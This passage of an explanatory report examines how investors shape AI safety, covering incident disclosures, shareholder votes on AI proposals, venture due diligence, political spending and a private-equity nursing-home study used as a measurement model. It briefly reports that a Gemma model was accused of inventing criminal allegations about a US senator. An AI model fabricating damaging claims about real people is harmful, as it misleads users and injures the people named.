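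Investors also can't price risks that companies don't disclose. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors. Disclosures covered only half of the incidents that the researchers could match to a company's filings. In most of the covered cases, the company had listed that type of risk before the incident. Companies disclosed technical failures far more often than harms to society, and the results suggest that they added a missing risk only when somebody could hold them to account for it. The study leaves open whether companies lost money from the incidents their disclosures didn't cover.

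### Votes on AI proposals

Shareholders of a listed American company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. Most AI proposals are requests for a report or a change in how the board oversees AI, and the company can usually ignore the result. Voting yes therefore requires little of an investor and is weaker evidence of its priorities than refusing to buy the shares would be.

The first wave of shareholder proposals concerned misinformation. In December 2023 Krist Novoselic, the former Nirvana bassist, presented a proposal asking Microsoft to report on the risk that its AI would spread false information. It won 21% of the vote (Fortune, 2024). Supporters included Norway's sovereign wealth fund and CalSTRS, which manages Californian teachers' pensions, according to Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*. Funds like these invest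 in almost every part of the market, so the universal-owner argument implies that they would care about this risk. Similar proposals followed at Meta and Alphabet in 2024, and trade unions asked Apple to report on its use of AI.

The results at Meta and Alphabet are hard to compare with the others because their founders hold special shares that carry ten votes each. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), Meta's founder controls 60.8% of its votes and Alphabet's founders control 52.9%, although in each case they own less than 20% of the company. If every share votes and the founders oppose a proposal, it can win at most 39.2% at Meta and 47.1% at Alphabet. Support of 10.2% at Meta therefore represents about 26% of the votes that the founder doesn't control. The 2026 estimates in the last column below use this method.

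| Meeting | Subject of the proposal | All votes | Without founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Misinformation | 21% | No special founder shares |
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on the use of AI | 37.5% | No special founder shares |
| Meta, May 2024 | Misinformation | Defeated | 56.3% or 53.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Misinformation | Defeated | 45.7% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Data centres and climate targets | 18.4% | No special founder shares |
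| Meta, 2026 | Sources of AI training data | 10.2% | About 26% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Sources of AI training data | 12.3% | About 26% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Board audit committee to oversee AI | 3.7% | About 8% |

Both figures for Meta in 2024 come from Open MIC, a nonprofit that helped file the proposals. Its *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) gives 56.3%, leaving out a small group of insiders as well as the founder, while another of its pages gives 53.6%. On either figure, a majority of Meta's ordinary shareholders voted for the report, but the founder's votes defeated the proposal.

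Support has fallen sharply since then. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, calculates that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Founders' votes can't explain the fall, because they counted in all three years. But the subjects of the proposals changed. By 2026 several concerned data centres' energy use, and a conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center, had filed the ones on training data. An Amazon proposal to set up an AI advisory council focused on workers won 0.001%. Glass Lewis concludes that investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the problem is clear and the proposed solution makes sense. None of the proposals it describes asked a company to delay or withhold a model.

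Some shareholder proposals make a commercial case for accuracy. One on misinformation at Google, posted on a platform run by PRI, argues that false output could threaten the company's business. It cites Google's removal of its Gemma model from one of its services in October 2025, after a US senator accused the model of inventing criminal allegations about her. NLPC (2025), the conservative group's account of an earlier privacy proposal at Alphabet, similarly argues that Google could stand out from Microsoft and Meta by protecting people's data. Activists with very different politics have told investors that being careful is good for business, but most investors have still voted against their proposals.

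Companies have also found it easier to keep proposals off the ballot. They used to ask staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to confirm that they could leave a proposal out. In November 2025 the SEC said it would stop reviewing most of these requests. Earlier that year Amazon had tried to exclude twelve proposals on various subjects. The SEC agreed to five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Alphabet and Meta rarely excluded proposals under the new policy, and the number of AI proposals across the three companies reached double figures for the first time.

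Filing a proposal can also expose an investor to a lawsuit. In 2024, ExxonMobil sued Arjuna Capital, the investment firm behind the misinformation proposals, over a climate proposal. Sustainable Investor reported that the case continued even after Arjuna promised never to file such a proposal at the company again.

None of these votes covered OpenAI or Anthropic, the two best-known independent developers. OpenAI isn't listed, and Anthropic had not held an annual meeting as a listed company by early December 2026. Anthropic's founders can also outvote everyone else on ordinary proposals.

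### What venture firms check

Due diligence is the checking a venture firm does before it invests. Amnesty International USA's *Silicon Shadows* (2023) examined the ten venture funds that had invested the most in generative AI and the two start-up accelerators most active in the field. The researchers read the firms' public policies, then wrote to senior lawyers or partners at each to check the findings.

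Three of the 12 firms mentioned a public commitment to responsible technology. One mentioned human rights explicitly, and one said it checked for human rights problems before investing. One helped the companies it funded with responsible technology, and two more were preparing to. An earlier Amnesty survey in July 2021 found that only one of 53 venture firms and accelerators "potentially" had adequate checks, according to Vice's *Venture Capitalists Don't Care About Human Rights Abuses, Amnesty Report Shows*.

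These surveys measure what firms say about themselves. A fund might question founders closely about safety without publishing a policy, or ignore a good policy it has published. Human rights checks also cover privacy and discrimination better than they cover the risk of a model helping someone make a weapon. But a fund that took these risks seriously could easily have said so in reply to Amnesty's letter, so the small numbers probably do reflect a low priority.

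In November 2023, more than 30 venture firms, including General Catalyst and Felicis, signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI organised by the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs. They promised to make reasonable efforts to consult the commitments during due diligence and to encourage the companies they funded to adopt them. Firms faced no penalty for breaking the commitments and could keep them without turning down any investment.

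Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter standard for such promises, which they say applies to investment funds as well as developers. To show who can say no, an organization must provide a named person, a date, a number that someone else can check, and a veto that somebody has used or tested. A venture firm could meet this standard by naming the partner who decides on AI safety, giving the date they took on the role, and reporting how many deals safety checks had changed or stopped. The 2023 commitments required none of this. If a fund reported that it had examined 200 AI companies and rejected four over safety, outsiders would learn more than they can from its signature on the commitments.

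### Investors' money in politics

Investors can also try to change the rules every developer must follow. In August 2025 a group including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in initial commitments for the 2026 elections. It supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI, and opposes differing state laws. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in OpenAI and led a funding round for Character.AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards.

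Political spending is better evidence of priorities than a voluntary pledge because it costs money. In this case, a venture firm helped pay for the campaign against stricter state rules, while a developer helped pay for the opposing side. However, a company that operates in every state could prefer a single national law, even a strict one, and critics of Anthropic suspect that heavier regulation would hurt its smaller competitors more than Anthropic itself. Donations show which laws a backer wants, but not what the backer says about testing to the developers it funds.

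### A well-measured case: private equity and nursing homes

Researchers have much better measurements of how owners affect safety in nursing homes than in AI companies. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied what happened to patients after private equity firms bought American nursing homes. These firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them later at a profit. The data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought in 128 deals. The researchers followed 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the government's health insurance for older Americans.

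The homes that private equity firms bought were already larger and more urban than other homes, so a simple comparison between the two groups could be misleading. The researchers therefore compared the change at each home after its purchase with the change over the same years at homes that hadn't changed owners. They also found that death rates had not begun to diverge before the purchases.

After a purchase, homes also admitted healthier patients, who were less likely to die whoever owned the building. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that patients tend to choose a nearby home (the median distance was 4.8 miles). Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm should have little to do with how ill a person is, so they could estimate the effect of private equity ownership on people who chose a home because it was close.

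Adjusting for distance changed the estimated effect of private equity ownership on the chance of dying during the stay or in the following 90 days from an increase of about 2%, relative to the average, to one of 11%. The 2% increase was 0.3 percentage points, which implies an average death rate of roughly 15%, so an 11% increase means about 17 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause of the extra deaths. After a purchase, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, the homes' official quality ratings fell, and their interest payments more than tripled. The homes hired more registered nurses, who handle the most medically complex work, and seemed to maintain quality for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mainly among healthier patients.

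The private equity industry disputed the findings. Its trade group cited a 2018 study that found no worse performance and a 2020 paper that found fewer Covid outbreaks in private equity homes, according to Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*. An early version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated a 10% increase and 20,150 lives lost, and many articles still quote those figures. The version that Gupta and colleagues published in a finance journal in 2024 gives 11%. They warn that the study can't show what would happen at homes that private equity firms chose not to buy, and that some patients did slightly better under the new owners.

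### Why nobody can do this for AI developers yet

A similar study of AI would need many developers, some of which changed owners at known dates, and a reliable count of harm at each. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and when one changes its funding, it usually changes much else too. OpenAI restructured in 2025 while competing fiercely with Google, and Anthropic listed its shares two months after calling for slower development, so nobody can separate the effect of the new owners from everything else.

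Serious accidents are rare, so it is hard to tell from accident counts whether investors affect a developer's safety. If five developers with growth-minded backers each had a 4% chance of a serious accident every year, and five with patient backers each had a 2% chance, we would expect two accidents in the first group and one in the second over ten years. Chance could easily produce that difference between groups with equal risk, or reverse it even when the first group's risk is twice as high.

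Medicare also records every patient's death in the same way, whoever owns the nursing home. AI has no equivalent record, and developers decide largely for themselves what to disclose, as Google did for nearly two months after learning of Gemini's break-ins. Developers also serve different customers. One that switched from serving teenagers to serving banks after a funding round might report fewer harmful conversations without having made its model safer, just as nursing homes looked safer after admitting healthier patients.

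Smaller AI companies would be more realistic to study. Hundreds of start-ups build products on other companies' models, and many of their funding dates are public. Researchers could test each product's accuracy with the same questions before and after a funding round, and compare the changes with those at similar start-ups that raised no money. They would still have to allow for investors choosing start-ups that were already improving, and the results would cover ordinary errors, not rare disasters at the largest developers.
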